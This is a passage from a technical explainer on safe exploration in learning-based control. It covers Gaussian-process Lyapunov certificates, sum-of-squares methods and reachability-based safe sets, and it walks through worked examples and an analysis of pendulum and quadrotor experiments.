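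In their conference slides, Berkenkamp and colleagues credit Bobiti and Lazar with the corresponding method for known systems. Learning adds the term with $\beta_n\sigma_n$, which shrinks only with experiments on the machine. An engineer can reduce the margin without risk to the hardware by refining the grid, which takes only computing time.

### Searching for the largest level set

A state that passes the check is not necessarily safe. Suppose that $V=x^2$ falls over time at every state between 1.5 and 2, but the bounds allow it to rise at 1.2. A system that starts at 1.7 moves inward and may get stuck before it reaches 1.2. In higher dimensions, it could also drift sideways into states that fail the check and escape from there. The algorithm therefore accepts only complete level sets. It looks for the largest $c$ such that every grid point with $V(x)\le c$ passes.

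The level sets are nested, so if one passes, all smaller ones pass too. A binary search can therefore find the largest $c$ that passes. Each step tests the midpoint of the remaining interval, then keeps the upper half if it passes and the lower half if it fails. The pendulum code described below searches to an accuracy of one ten-billionth of the largest value of $V$ on the grid, which takes 34 halvings.

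The new certified set is the union of this level set and the initial safe set. The algorithm takes its next measurement at the point in this set where the GP's standard deviation is largest. Berkenkamp and colleagues prove how far the set will eventually grow for a variant of this algorithm.

### A scalar example, and the hole at the target

The whole procedure fits on one line for the made-up system $\dot x=-x+g(x)$ with $V=x^2$. Suppose the data show that $|g(x)|\le b\,x^2$. Then

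$$\dot V=2x\,(-x+g(x))\le-2x^2+2b|x|^3=-2x^2\,(1-b|x|).$$

The right-hand side is negative whenever $0<|x|<1/b$. With $b=1$, the certified set is $|x|<1$. If new measurements halve $b$, it becomes $|x|<2$. The set grows only because the data have excluded the worst dynamics functions, while the system and the controller stay the same.

Now add the margin of the grid. A Lipschitz constant of 20 and a spacing of 0.001 give $L\tau=0.02$, so a grid point passes only if

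$$2x^2\,(1-b|x|)>0.02.$$

This barely changes the outer limits, which move from 1 to 0.990 and from 2 to 1.995. Near zero, however, the left-hand side is tiny, and the check fails for every $|x|$ below about 0.11 with $b=1$ and below about 0.10 with $b=0.5$. It always fails at the target, because $\dot V$ is exactly zero there. Since every level set contains the target, no level set passes, and the algorithm would certify nothing without a further provision.

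More data cannot close this hole. Even if the engineer knew that $g$ was zero everywhere, the condition would be $2x^2>0.02$, which still fails when $|x|$ is below 0.1. A finer grid shrinks the hole only slowly, because the hole's radius is about $\sqrt{L\tau/2}$. Reducing the radius from 0.1 to 0.01 requires a grid a hundred times finer.

This is why the initial safe set must cover the neighbourhood of the target. With an initial set of $|x|\le0.2$, the algorithm only has to check the grid points further out, and these pass all the way to 0.990. Outside the initial set, $V$ keeps falling until the state enters it, and the assumption about the initial set covers what happens afterwards. An initial set of $|x|\le0.05$ would be safe but useless, because the states between 0.05 and 0.10 would still fail the check. Taken literally, the main theorem of the 2016 paper requires every point in the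 level set to pass the check, including those near the target, but a grid point at the target cannot pass. The variant in the appendix, like the published code, counts the initial set as safe from the start.

The error bound can also produce a hole. In the example, the bound on $g$ shrinks to zero at the target. If it were a constant $e$ instead, then $\dot V\le-2x^2+2e|x|$, where the right-hand side is negative only for $|x|>e$. This hole would remain even on an infinitely fine grid. A useful model of $g$ must therefore have an error bound that is zero at the target and grows only gradually around it.

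Recent work on neural-network Lyapunov functions faces the same difficulty and also usually treats the centre separately. The box-by-box check in *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) leaves out a small ball around the target. *Universal Approximation of Maximal Lyapunov Functions with Anchored Neural Networks* (2026) covers the inner neighbourhood with a separate mathematical bound and uses a numerical solver to check only the shell outside it. This second approach replaces the assumed initial set with a proof, but the proof needs a bound on the dynamics near the target, which is not automatically available when the dynamics are unknown.

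### The pendulum simulation

Berkenkamp and colleagues tested the algorithm on the simulated pendulum described earlier, with a prior model that was 0.05 kg too light and had no friction. The initial safe set reached 5 degrees of lean and 10 degrees per second.

The prior model overestimates how far the pendulum can lean while the motor still holds it. In that model, gravity's torque is 0.49 newton-metres per radian of lean, so the motor's 0.37 newton-metres could hold the pendulum at up to 43 degrees. As a result, the region computed from the prior model alone included unsafe states, while the region learned from 100 measurements stayed inside the true one.

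In a copy of the code, notebook.community's *inverted pendulum*, the grid spacing of $\tau=0.002$ is in scaled units and corresponds to 0.06 degrees of lean and about 0.5 degrees per second. The grid covers leans up to 15 degrees and has about 250,000 points. After every measurement, the program computes a new GP prediction at each point. All 100 rounds take roughly a minute on a laptop.

The GP models only the angular acceleration, because the angle's rate of change is the angular velocity by definition. Its kernel is the product of a linear and a Matérn kernel. The linear factor makes the standard deviation zero at the upright position and lets it grow with distance from it, which avoids the second kind of hole described above.

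In each round, the program picks the most uncertain grid point in the certified set and looks up the true acceleration there, without noise. It does not simulate the pendulum's motion. The experiment therefore tests whether the certificate is correct, but not whether a controller could bring the pendulum to the chosen states or keep it in the set on the way.

The program computes the "true region" as the largest ellipse in which $V$ decreases under the true equations. This $V$ does not certify states just outside the ellipse, but the pendulum does not necessarily fall from them. The comparison still shows that the prior model certifies states that $V$ does not certify under the true equations, which is the error the method is meant to prevent.

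The run uses less strict constants than the theorem. Berkenkamp and colleagues fixed the confidence scaling at 2 and replaced the single worst-case Lipschitz constant with local ones that hold only with high probability under the kernel. The notebook.community code also uses the prior model's acceleration with its sign in one term where the derivation needs its absolute value, so the margin is too small at some states. The learned region still stayed inside the true one, which is encouraging, but this is one run on one system, and the theorem does not explain the result.

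Even with perfect knowledge of $g$, the learned region would not have reached the true one, because the algorithm requires $\dot V<-L\tau$ rather than $\dot V<0$. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) identifies this conservatism and the need for an initial safe set as the approach's two practical bottlenecks.

### Getting more from the same grid

Much of the conservatism comes from using one Lipschitz constant and one grid spacing everywhere. *GP3* (Lederer, Kessler and Hirche, 2020) divides the state space into boxes and computes a separate Lipschitz constant for each, using upper and lower bounds on the kernel's slope within the box. Only boxes that fail the check need to be split. The calculations for each box are independent, so a graphics processor can do many at once. However, the method analyses only the GP's mean prediction, so a safety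 proof would still have to add the error bound.

Hsieh, Waga and Suenaga (2025), in *Certifying Lyapunov Stability of Black-Box Nonlinear Systems via Counterexample Guided Synthesis*, replace the even grid with triangles (or their higher-dimensional equivalents) whose corners are sampled states. A solver searches each triangle for a state where no single corner's sample is enough to prove that $V$ falls, and they sample the system there. If $V$ rises at that state, the candidate $V$ is wrong. If $V$ falls, the triangle was too large, and the new sample splits it. An earlier method with evenly spaced samples needed 9 million for the Van der Pol oscillator, a standard two-dimensional test system. Hsieh and colleagues report proofs for two- and three-dimensional systems with a few thousand samples, in the best case less than 0.01% of the earlier number.

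Their samples are measurements of the system itself, taken where the proof is hardest, and a safe explorer may not be allowed to go there. The idea still applies to the grid, because checking a grid point requires only a GP prediction. Most of the 250,000 points in the pendulum simulation were either deep inside the certified set or too far outside it to matter.

A finer grid does not help if $V$ has the wrong shape. A quadratic function has elliptical level sets, and the search stops at the first ellipse that touches a failing state, even if the safe region extends much further in other directions. *The Lyapunov Neural Network* (2018) instead trains a neural network as the Lyapunov function, so that its level sets adapt to the shape of the largest safe region. The demonstration again uses a simulated pendulum.

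### Replacing the grid with sums of squares

If a polynomial can be written as a sum of squares, it is nonnegative at every state, so no grid is needed to check the inequality. For example, $x^2-2x+2 = (x-1)^2+1^2$. Sum-of-squares optimisation searches numerically for such decompositions. *Bayesian Safe Learning and Control with Sum-of-Squares Analysis and Polynomial Kernels* (Devonport, Yin and Arcak, 2020) uses it to certify regions of attraction for a learned model.

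They give the GP a polynomial kernel, $k(x,y)=\sum_{j=1}^{p}\alpha_j^2\,(x^\top y)^j$. The GP's mean is then a polynomial of degree $p$ and its variance a polynomial of degree $2p$. The kernel has no constant term, so the error bound shrinks to zero at the target. Let $d$ be the difference between the true dynamics and the mean, with each component $d_i$ at most $\eta\sigma_i(x)$ in size. The optimisation looks for a level $c$ and polynomials $s$ and $s_i$, themselves sums of squares, such that

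$$-\dot V-\varepsilon\bigl(\|x\|^2+\|d\|^2\bigr)-s\,(c-V)-\sum_i s_i\,\bigl(\eta^2\sigma_i^2-d_i^2\bigr)$$

is a sum of squares. Inside the level set, $c-V$ is not negative. For every error within the bounds, neither is $\eta^2\sigma_i^2-d_i^2$. The expression can then be non-negative only if $\dot V$ is at most $-\varepsilon(\|x\|^2+\|d\|^2)$, so $V$ falls at every state in the set other than the target.

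There is still a margin, but it shrinks towards the target as fast as $\dot V$ does. In the scalar example, replacing the constant margin 0.02 with $0.02\,x^2$ gives the condition $2(1-b|x|)>0.02$. With $b=1$, this holds for every $|x|$ below 0.99, however close to the target, so there is no longer a hole that an initial set must cover.

Devonport and colleagues therefore use optimisation to compute an initial safe controller from the prior model instead of assuming one. After each batch of data, they compute a new controller and a new $V$, so their method goes beyond the fixed-controller setting. It still needs prior knowledge, because the first region is safe only if the error bounds contain the true dynamics before any data are collected, and those bounds depend entirely on the kernel constants the engineer chooses.

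To collect data, they replace the stabilising controller with one that steers towards states of high variance. At each moment, the new controller solves a small optimisation problem whose constraints forbid any action that could make $V$ rise for some model error within the bounds. The state therefore stays in the certified set throughout, whereas the 2016 paper assumes a way of reaching the chosen states. *Safe Exploration for Nonlinear Processes Using Online Gaussian Process Learning* (2026) similarly uses a linear prior model, a GP for the remaining error and an optimisation at every step. It reports no safety violations on a polynomial test system and a three-tank process, and lists hardware tests as a next step.

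Devonport and colleagues use the pendulum from 2016 as their example, with the same 30-degree limit. Because the torque limit makes the dynamics nonlinear in the action, they treat the torque as a third state variable and let the controller set its rate of change. The kernel has degree 3, $V$ and the controller have degree 4, and $\eta$ is fixed at 3. Before any data is collected, the certificate covers leans from rest of up to about 4.5 degrees. After a single simulated exploratory trajectory that starts at 3 degrees, the certified range grows to 16.5 degrees.

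This much growth took one trajectory rather than 100 separate measurements, but the task was easier because the prior model already has the correct mass and friction. As long as the torque stays below its limit, only the difference between the sine and a straight line is left to learn, and that difference is 1.4% at 16.5 degrees. Most of the growth probably came from showing that an unknown term with wide error bars was small. The example includes a second simulated trajectory, starting at 14 degrees, but no third region computed from it, so it does not show how close to 30 degrees the method would get.

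The optimisation problem is not convex, so the program alternates between improving $V$ and improving the controller and the level, and may stop before it finds the largest region. The unknown dynamics must also be close to a polynomial, which excludes systems with jumps, as Devonport and colleagues acknowledge.

The proof also has a gap when the dynamics are only approximately polynomial. Devonport and colleagues treat the difference between the true function and the approximating polynomial as extra measurement noise. The resulting error bound holds for the polynomial, but the machine follows the true function, and the stability condition does not account for the difference. Even a small difference could matter near the target, where $\dot V$ is close to zero. The certificate is therefore strictly valid only if the unknown part is a polynomial of the chosen degree.

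## Changing the controller while the region grows

A certified region can stop growing even when the model is nearly perfect, because the controller cannot stabilize the system from states further out. In 2017, Berkenkamp and colleagues therefore let the policy change along with the region. This complicates the proof because a state is safe only under a particular policy. The old policy's certificates do not carry over to a new one, and a policy that performs better on average can have a smaller region of attraction.

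### One state, two policies

A made-up system with a single state variable shows how this happens:

$$x_{t+1}=1.2\,x_t+u_t+g(x_t),\qquad |g(x)|\le0.1\,|x|.$$

With no control, the state moves away from zero by roughly 20% per step. Two policies push back with an action half the size of $x$, capped at 0.15 for the weak policy and 0.3 for the strong one. Suppose the true $g$ is zero and the system starts at 0.8. The strong policy moves it to 0.66 and eventually to zero. The weak policy moves it to 0.81, then to 0.82, and the state keeps growing. So 0.8 is safe under the strong policy but not the weak one.

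A certificate must also allow for the worst $g$, which pushes the state out to $1.3x$ before the action pulls it back. The Lyapunov function $v=x^2$ then falls for $|x|<0.5$ under the weak policy and for $|x|<1$ under the strong one. If a learning algorithm replaces the strong policy with the weak one to save energy, it halves the region. The pendulum in the 2017 paper instead starts with a weak policy because its designers' model has too low a mass, so the policy applies too little torque.

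### Actions for a policy and actions for an experiment

The algorithm has to decide which actions a new policy may use and which actions are allowed as experiments. Berkenkamp and colleagues define a separate set of state-action pairs for each purpose. Both sets use an upper bound on $v$ at the next state, written here as $\bar v_n(x,u)$. This bound is the value of $v$ at the predicted next state plus an allowance for model error.

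The set $D_n$ contains the pairs that provably lower the Lyapunov function:

$$D_n=\{(x,u):\ \bar v_n(x,u)<v(x)-m\},$$

where $m$ is the margin that covers the states between grid points. A policy that chooses a pair from $D_n$ at every grid state of a level set brings the system to the target from anywhere in that level set.

The set $S_n$ contains the pairs that are safe to try once. If the current policy $\pi_n$ has the certified region $v(x)\le c_n$, then

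$$S_n=\{(x,u):\ v(x)\le c_n\ \text{ and }\ \bar v_n(x,u)\le c_n\}.$$

The experiment starts inside the region and provably ends inside it, so $\pi_n$ can take over at the next step, although $v$ may rise during the experiment.

In the example, suppose the weak policy is in use and its certified region is $|x|\le0.45$, a little less than 0.5 because of the grid margin. At $x=0.2$, an outward push of $u=0.15$ would move the state to between 0.37 and 0.41. This is inside the region, so the pair $(x,u)$ is in $S_n$. It isn't in $D_n$, because $v$ rises from 0.04 to as much as 0.17. Trying the push once is harmless and shows how the system responds to an outward action, which the policy would never take there. It would be dangerous to use as a policy, because a second push of the same size would move the state to about 0.62, well outside the region.

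At $x=0.8$ with $u=-0.3$, the next state lies between 0.58 and 0.74, so $v$ certainly falls and the pair is in $D_n$. The state 0.8 is outside the current region, so the pair is not in $S_n$. The controller may not go there to test it, but it can still use such pairs to build a new policy. Changing to the strong policy nearly doubles the region without new measurements, because the model was already accurate enough and only the policy was limiting the region.

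Inside the current region, every pair in $D_n$ is also in $S_n$, because $v$ starts at or below $c_n$ and falls, so it ends below $c_n$. Some pairs in $S_n$ are not in $D_n$, as the outward push shows.

Berkenkamp and colleagues use stricter versions of both sets in their proof about exploration. These versions add a pair only if it is close enough to one already in $S_{n-1}$, and Lipschitz constants determine how close it must be. The practical algorithm instead checks the GP's bound at each pair directly, which usually generalises further from the same data.

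### Optimising the policy and the region together

Ideally, the algorithm would choose the policy and the level at the same time:

$$(\pi_n,c_n)=\arg\max_{\pi,\,c}\ c\quad\text{such that } (x,\pi(x))\in D_n \text{ for all grid states with } v(x)\le c.$$

It is not enough for every state to have some action in $D_n$. A single policy has to select all these actions without changing too abruptly from one state to the next, because the grid check only covers the gaps between grid points if the policy is Lipschitz continuous. The margin makes this explicit:

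$$m=\bigl(L_vL_f(L_\pi+1)+L_v\bigr)\,\tau,$$

where $L_v$, $L_f$ and $L_\pi$ are the Lipschitz constants of the Lyapunov function, the dynamics and the policy, and $\tau$ is the grid's resolution. If $L_v$ and $L_f$ are both 1, a policy with $L_\pi=2$ needs a margin of $4\tau$, and one with $L_\pi=10$ needs $12\tau$. A very steep policy can therefore have a smaller certified region than a gentle one, even if it stabilises the system better.

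Changing the policy also weakens the assumption about the initial safe set. As the previous section showed, the grid check always fails close to the target, so the certificate relies on the initial set to cover those states. But the engineer assumed only that this set is safe under the initial policy $\pi_0$, and it may not be safe under a later one. The 2017 theory handles this correctly by defining $S_0$ as a set of pairs $(x,\pi_0(x))$, which exempts only $\pi_0$'s actions from the check. The pendulum notebook in *safe learning*, the code that accompanies the paper, stores the initial set as states alone and keeps it fixed when the policy changes. The new policy probably stabilises the pendulum near the upright position too, but the certificate does not prove it. An engineer could fix this by switching back to $\pi_0$ whenever the pendulum enters the initial set, provided that $\pi_0$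 keeps it there.

### The practical algorithm

Berkenkamp and colleagues describe the joint optimisation as intractable in general. It also doesn't account for performance, so it would select a slow, wasteful policy over a quick one with a slightly smaller region. Their practical algorithm instead improves the policy first, then finds how large the new policy's region is. It starts with the initial policy and a GP model, and repeats the following steps.

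**Update the policy.** The policy is a neural network, and gradient descent adjusts its weights to reduce

$$\sum_x\Bigl[r(x,\pi(x))+\rho\,J\bigl(\mu_{n-1}(x,\pi(x))\bigr)+\lambda\bigl(\bar v_n(x,\pi(x))-v(x)+m\bigr)\Bigr].$$

Here $r$ is the immediate cost of a state and action, $J$ is the predicted long-term cost from the next state, and $\rho$ is a discount factor slightly below 1 that gives later costs less weight. The last term is the decrease condition, written as a penalty with weight $\lambda$. It pushes $v$ down and favours actions whose effects the model predicts accurately, because uncertainty raises $\bar v_n$. It also favours policies whose actions change gradually with the state, because $m$ grows with $L_\pi$.

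A penalty cannot guarantee that the condition holds. With $\lambda$ fixed at 1, as in the experiment, gradient descent may leave a violation at one state if doing so lowers costs elsewhere. The algorithm's safety therefore depends entirely on the next step.

With the new policy fixed, the algorithm finds the largest certified level $c_n$ using the level-set search from the previous section, now in discrete time. A bad policy update can make the certified region small at this step, but it cannot produce a false certificate.

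The algorithm measures at the state-action pair in $S_n$ for which the bounds on $v$ at the next state are furthest apart. It can avoid computing the whole set by drawing random states from the region and testing a few actions at each. Berkenkamp and colleagues recommend testing actions close to the current policy's, because gradient descent changes the policy only a little at a time, and data about very different actions would rarely help to certify the next policy.

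The controller brings the system to the chosen state, applies the chosen action once and then follows $\pi_n$ again. On the way there, it may take any exploratory action that provably keeps the next state in the region, and otherwise it uses $\pi_n$'s action. It needs exploratory actions to reach states further out because $\pi_n$ always reduces $v$.

**Refit the model.** The new measurement goes into the GP, and the loop starts again.

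If the region shrinks after a policy update, the algorithm can go back to the previous policy, whose certificate remains valid as long as the error bounds behind it were correct. The engineer has to store the Lyapunov function and level along with the policy, because the certificate includes them. The algorithm can switch to a new policy only when the system is inside the new region. Neither switch requires fast computation, because the machine can run under a certified policy for as long as a computer needs to work out the next one.

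This version keeps the safety guarantee but not the guarantee of complete exploration, as Berkenkamp and colleagues acknowledge. The theoretical algorithm provably explores everything that a safe learner with the same knowledge could reach, up to a chosen accuracy, but the proof requires the best policy at every step. Gradient descent may find a suboptimal policy, which makes the certified region too small. $S_n$ then excludes the measurements that would have helped, and the region stops growing even though a larger one could be certified.

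### A value function as the Lyapunov function

Each of these steps needs a Lyapunov function, and a quadratic one designed for the initial policy may suit later policies poorly. Berkenkamp and colleagues use the policy's value function, which is the total future cost from each state. Without discounting, it satisfies

$$v(x)=r(x,\pi(x))+v(x_{\text{next}}).$$

If $r$ is positive everywhere except at the target, then $v(x_{\text{next}})=v(x)-r<v(x)$, so $v$ falls at every step because the remaining sum no longer includes the current step's $r$. Berkenkamp and colleagues print this inequality backwards, as $v(x)\le v(x_{\text{next}})$. Their conclusion that $v$ is a Lyapunov function is still correct for an undiscounted sum, and their algorithm checks the condition in the right direction.

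The experiment, however, uses a discounted sum, and the argument then needs an extra condition. With a discount factor $\rho$,

$$v(x)=r+\rho\,v(x_{\text{next}}),\qquad\text{so}\qquad v(x_{\text{next}})=\frac{v(x)-r}{\rho}.$$

This is less than $v(x)$ only if

$$r>(1-\rho)\,v(x).$$

In *safe learning*, $\rho$ is 0.98, so the value function $v$ falls only where the immediate cost is more than 2% of the discounted total. A fallen pendulum that lies still has the same cost $r$ at every step. Its discounted total is $r/0.02=50r$, and 2% of that is $r$, so $v$ stays constant. Discounting can also give a finite value to a system that diverges. If $x_{t+1}=1.005\,x_t$ and the cost is $x^2$, the state grows forever, but the discounted total is about $98x^2$. Two percent of that is $1.97x^2$, which is more than the immediate cost, so $v$ rises and the system correctly fails the check.

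The condition can also fail for a system that does reach the target, if the cost is low at the current state and high at later ones. For example, if the total discounted cost is 10 and the immediate cost is 0.1, the value rises from 10 to $9.9/0.98\approx10.1$ at the next state. The current state then fails the grid check, although it is safe. A discount factor closer to 1 makes this less common.

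The value function has two further sources of error. It describes the GP's mean prediction, which may differ from the real system's behavior, and a computer can only approximate the function. The pendulum code interpolates it between points on a 55 by 55 grid. These errors affect only the size of the region, because the value function is a candidate until it passes the worst-case check.

Changing the policy makes it harder to compare safe regions between rounds. The theory assumes one fixed Lyapunov function, so successive regions are larger or smaller level sets of the same function. In the experiment, the value function serves as the Lyapunov function and changes with the policy, so a new region may gain some states and lose others.

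### The pendulum experiment

Berkenkamp and colleagues tested the algorithm on a simulated inverted pendulum, which has only two state variables. The prior model had the same errors as in 2016. The policy was a neural network with two hidden layers of 32 units each, and the algorithm took 50 measurements.

Under the initial policy, the certified region was a small area around the upright position. After 50 measurements, the optimised policy's certified region was visibly larger and lay inside that policy's true region of attraction. Berkenkamp and colleagues plot the regions but do not give their areas. They report that the pendulum never fell during learning. The optimised policy also controlled the pendulum much better than the initial one.

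The code, which may differ in detail from the run in the paper, takes the measurements in five batches of ten and updates the policy after each batch with 200 steps of gradient descent. The initial safe set is a level set of a quadratic function and extends about 7% of the way to the corner of the grid where that function is largest. The loop has no option to return to an earlier policy, so it keeps whatever region the new policy has.

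As in the 2016 simulation, the code takes a measurement by evaluating the true equations at the chosen state and action, without simulating the path to that state or back from it. "Never fell" therefore refers to 50 separate steps, each of which started in the certified region and was meant to end there.

The exploratory actions were also very cautious. At each candidate state, the code limits the choice to the policy's own torque and torques that differ from it by 2% of the maximum, or about 0.007 newton-metres. An outward push like the one in the made-up example would rarely be included. The algorithm learned mostly by visiting different states rather than by trying unusual actions.

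More seriously, the code uses the true system to set the constants of the safety check. It sets most of the kernel's variances from the squared differences between the true linearised dynamics and the prior model's. For those terms, the true error is at most one standard deviation from the prior prediction before any data arrive, so error bars of two standard deviations easily contain it. The Lipschitz constant of the dynamics also comes from the true equations. The experiment shows that the policy and region can improve together when the constants are good, but an engineer with an unknown machine would have to guess them.

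### Moving to larger systems

The pendulum's grid has 2,001 by 1,501 points, or about three million. Adding a second pair of state variables with the same range and spacing would raise that to about nine trillion. For larger systems, Berkenkamp and colleagues suggest an adaptive grid that is finer only where the check is close to failing. Their code also includes an example with four state variables, a pendulum on a moving cart. That example trains a neural-network policy on the known equations and estimates the region by simulating trajectories, so it avoids learning the dynamics and proving the region safe, which are the two hardest parts of the problem.

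Later work on neural-network controllers has mostly focused on the proof. *Lyapunov Neural Network with Region of Attraction Search* (2024) searches for a controller and a Lyapunov function that together maximise the region, much like the joint optimisation above, and demonstrates the search on systems with two to four dimensions. *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback* (2024) replaces general-purpose logic solvers with tools for verifying neural networks. The general-purpose solvers work poorly when a single proof has to cover a controller, the dynamics and a Lyapunov function, and worse when the controller must also estimate the state from sensor readings.

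The same paper criticises earlier methods for requiring the Lyapunov function to decrease throughout a region fixed in advance, when a proof needs it to decrease only inside the region of attraction. The 2017 penalty has a similar weakness. It sums over the whole grid, which in the code extends to leans of 60 degrees, where a pendulum starting at rest will fall whatever the policy does. The training effort used on such states could have gone to those near the edge of the region of attraction, where a better action would enlarge it.

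These solvers can also verify controllers computed from data. *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) computes a neural controller for an iron ball held up by a magnet, a system with three state variables. In this numerical example, a solver confirms the Lyapunov conditions over a whole continuous region, so the proof needs no grid. The Lyapunov function also decreases at many states outside the largest certified level set. Some of those states may be safe, but this certificate cannot include them because a trajectory starting there might pass through states where the function increases.

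Even with better verification, safe exploration still needs a rough model, an initial safe set and a backup controller. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) avoids the need for a model by learning the task without one and using a separate filter to block unsafe actions. This simplifies learning, but the filter still has to determine which actions are safe.

*On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (2026) treats the safe region and the model as dependent on each other, since the safe region limits which data the controller can collect, and the data limit the next safe region. It questions the tendency in GP-based work to put the model first, on the assumption that the largest safe region requires the most accurate model. In the 2017 algorithm, the policy is also part of the cycle. A weak policy has a small safe region,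 which provides data only from near the target, and a model based on such data may be too uncertain further out to certify a stronger policy.

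## Growing invariant sets with reachability analysis and barrier functions

A Lyapunov certificate proves that the system returns to its target, which is more than safety requires. A drone that must avoid the floor and the ceiling does not have to return to any particular height, and a car approaching a wall only has to be able to stop in time. Reachability analysis and barrier functions certify only that the controller can keep the system out of a forbidden region forever, starting from any state in the set. Because the system does not have to return to a target, the certified sets can be larger, and the learner can move freely inside them.

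### A braking car

Suppose a car drives towards a wall at speed $v$, and its brakes can slow it by $a=5$ m/s². A slope or tailwind of unknown strength reduces this by up to $d$. In the worst case, the car slows by $a-d$, and its stopping distance is

$$\frac{v^2}{2(a-d)}.$$

At 10 m/s, the stopping distance is 25 m if $d=3$ and 12.5 m if measurements have shown that $d$ is at most 1. The safe set contains every combination of distance and speed that leaves enough room to stop, so it grows as measurements lower the bound on $d$. At 20 m from the wall, lowering the bound from 3 to 1 raises the highest certified speed from 8.9 to 12.6 m/s.

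A more precise model does not always enlarge the set. If the data show that the disturbance is between 2.8 and 3 m/s², the model is very precise, but the car still needs 25 m to stop. If the disturbance could be as strong as the brakes, only a stationary car is safe.

### Model error as an opponent

For the car, full braking is always the best response and the largest disturbance is always the worst case. In most systems, the best response and the worst disturbance are not obvious. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability finds both by treating safety as a game. The controller tries to keep the system out of the forbidden region, while an imaginary opponent tries to push it in by choosing the model error $g$ from a set $D(x)$ at each state $x$.

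Akametalu and colleagues used this method in 2014, and Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues (2017), in *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems*, developed it further. Both papers describe the constraints by a function $l(x)$ that is negative only in the forbidden region. For the car, $l$ is the distance $s$ to the wall. The value $V(x)$ of the game is the lowest $l$ that the system will ever reach if both sides play perfectly. For the moving car,

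$$V=s-\frac{v^2}{2(a-d)},$$

which is the distance left when it stops. The safe set is $V\ge0$. High values of $V$ are good here, whereas a Lyapunov function is lowest at the target.

To find $V$ for other systems, a computer starts with $V=l$ on a grid of states, as if the game ended immediately. It then makes the game longer and longer by solving

$$\min\Bigl\{l(x)-V,\ \frac{\partial V}{\partial t}+\max_u\min_{g\in D(x)}\frac{\partial V}{\partial x}\bigl(h(x,u)+g\bigr)\Bigr\}=0$$

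backwards in time. The max-min term is the rate at which $V$ changes along a trajectory when the controller pushes it up and the opponent pushes it down. The first term keeps $V$ from exceeding $l$, because the lowest value on a trajectory cannot be higher than the value at its start. Once $V$ stops changing, the safe set is valid for an unlimited time. The action $u$ that achieves the maximum at each state is the safe policy, which the controller can read from a table while the machine is running.

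The result is the largest set of states from which a controller can keep the system within the constraints despite any errors in $D(x)$. It therefore contains every Lyapunov level set that meets the same constraints and remains invariant under the same errors. It can still be smaller than the truly safe set, because the analysis assumes a worst-case error that can change from moment to moment, whereas the real error is a fixed function of the state.

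The learner may take any action while $V$ is positive. When $V$ reaches zero, the safe policy overrides the learner. With $d=1$, a car travelling at 10 m/s must brake fully once it is 12.5 m from the wall.

With this method, the engineer assumes an initial bound on the model error and computes the initial safe set by solving the game, rather than assuming the set. The guarantee depends on that bound. Both papers also assume that the error depends on the state but not on the action, which would exclude brakes that fade under hard use.

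### Learning the bound from flight data

A GP fitted to the errors measured during operation gives a new $D(x)$ at every grid state, which is the interval within about two standard deviations of the mean. If the GP for the car has a mean of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 0.3, $D(x)$ runs from −0.2 to 1.0, so the car can stop from 10 m/s within 12.5 m. The computer then solves the game again with the new $D(x)$. Both papers also re-estimate the kernel's constants from each batch of data.

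Such 95% bounds hold at each state separately, but a safety proof needs them to hold at all states at once. In *Gaussian Process Data-Driven Hamiltonian for Probabilistic Safe Set Construction* (2026), Oh, Kim and colleagues calculated how much wider the bounds must be to do this. They drew 1,000 possible dynamics functions from the GP, found each function's largest normalised deviation from the mean over the whole grid, and set $\beta$ to a high quantile of these values.

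In a simulation with two state variables and 100 noise-free measurements, 99% confidence required a factor of 5.3, and the resulting safe set contained 71% of the true one. A more cautious formula that also covers the states between grid points gave a factor of 7.3 and recovered 55%. A method that used a single Lipschitz constant computed from the true dynamics recovered 51%.

So a joint bound can still certify a useful set, at least when the true dynamics are a random draw from the GP, as they were in this simulation. However, Oh and colleagues spread their measurements over a square, half of which was forbidden. A safe explorer could not have collected all of these data, so its error bounds near the edge would probably have been wider.

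### Contracting the set when the data disagree

A wrong bound can make the safe policy fail, and recomputing $V$ takes time. Both papers therefore compare the error bound with new measurements as they arrive. The method relies on the fact that the controller can also keep the state inside any level set $V\ge c$ of the game's solution with $c\ge0$, and the error bound only has to be correct on that set's boundary.

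Suppose the last 3 m of road before the wall are icy, and the disturbance there exceeds its assumed bound. The original safe set is then invalid, because its edge crosses the ice. But every state on the edge of the smaller set $V\ge4$ is at least 4 m from the wall. A car that treats this edge as its limit stops before the ice, even though its model of the ice is wrong.

Akametalu and colleagues measure the reliability of the bound by

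$$\lambda=1-\frac{|g-\mu|}{w},$$

where $g$ is the measured error, $\mu$ is the GP's mean and $w$ is half the width of the bound. The margin $\lambda$ is 1 if the prediction is exact, 0 at the edge of the bound and negative outside it. If $\lambda$ falls to 0.1 or below, the controller contracts the safe set to the current level of $V$ and applies the safe policy. For example, if the car could still stop 6 m before the wall, $V\ge6$ becomes its new safe set. The limit stays there until a new model is ready, unless a later warning raises it further.

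The proof requires that the bound still be correct at the current state and on the edge of at least one level set between that state and the original boundary. The controller does not need to identify which one. Some warnings will be false alarms, because even if the GP is right, the error exceeds 90% of a two-standard-deviation bound at about 7% of states.

Fisac and colleagues instead calculate the probability that the old bound holds at the current state, given all measurements so far. If this probability falls below a threshold, the safe policy takes over until confidence recovers. They also propose a stronger test of whether the bound holds along the whole edge of some level set. However, the available numerical methods could evaluate the joint probability for only about 25 points at a time, so their experiments checked only the current state. They describe this local test as a useful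 heuristic that does not guarantee safety over the whole flight.

### The quadrotor experiments

Both teams tested their methods on real quadrotors. A separate controller stabilized sideways motion, so the learning and safety analysis covered only vertical flight.

Akametalu and colleagues modelled the vehicle's height, vertical speed and rotor speed, and required the height to stay between 0.5 and 2.8 m. They deliberately chose a 60-second reference path that violated these limits. On the first run, the controller used a cautious, fixed error bound, and the measurements were consistent with it. The GP fitted to these data then produced a safe set that was too large. Five seconds into the second run, a measurement came close to the edge of the GP's error bound, and the controller contracted the set. It did so several times and kept the vehicle inside the contracted set. A third set computed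 after this run was between the first two in size.

Another test compared flights with and without the check. The initial error bound was ten times smaller than before and wrong everywhere, and the reference path stayed within the height limits. Without the check, the quadrotor left its computed safe set several times and hit the ground twice. With the check, the controller detected the errors immediately and retreated to the state it had computed to be safest until it could compute a new model. The proof's conditions did not hold in this test, because the measured error was already outside the bound, but the retreat still prevented a crash.

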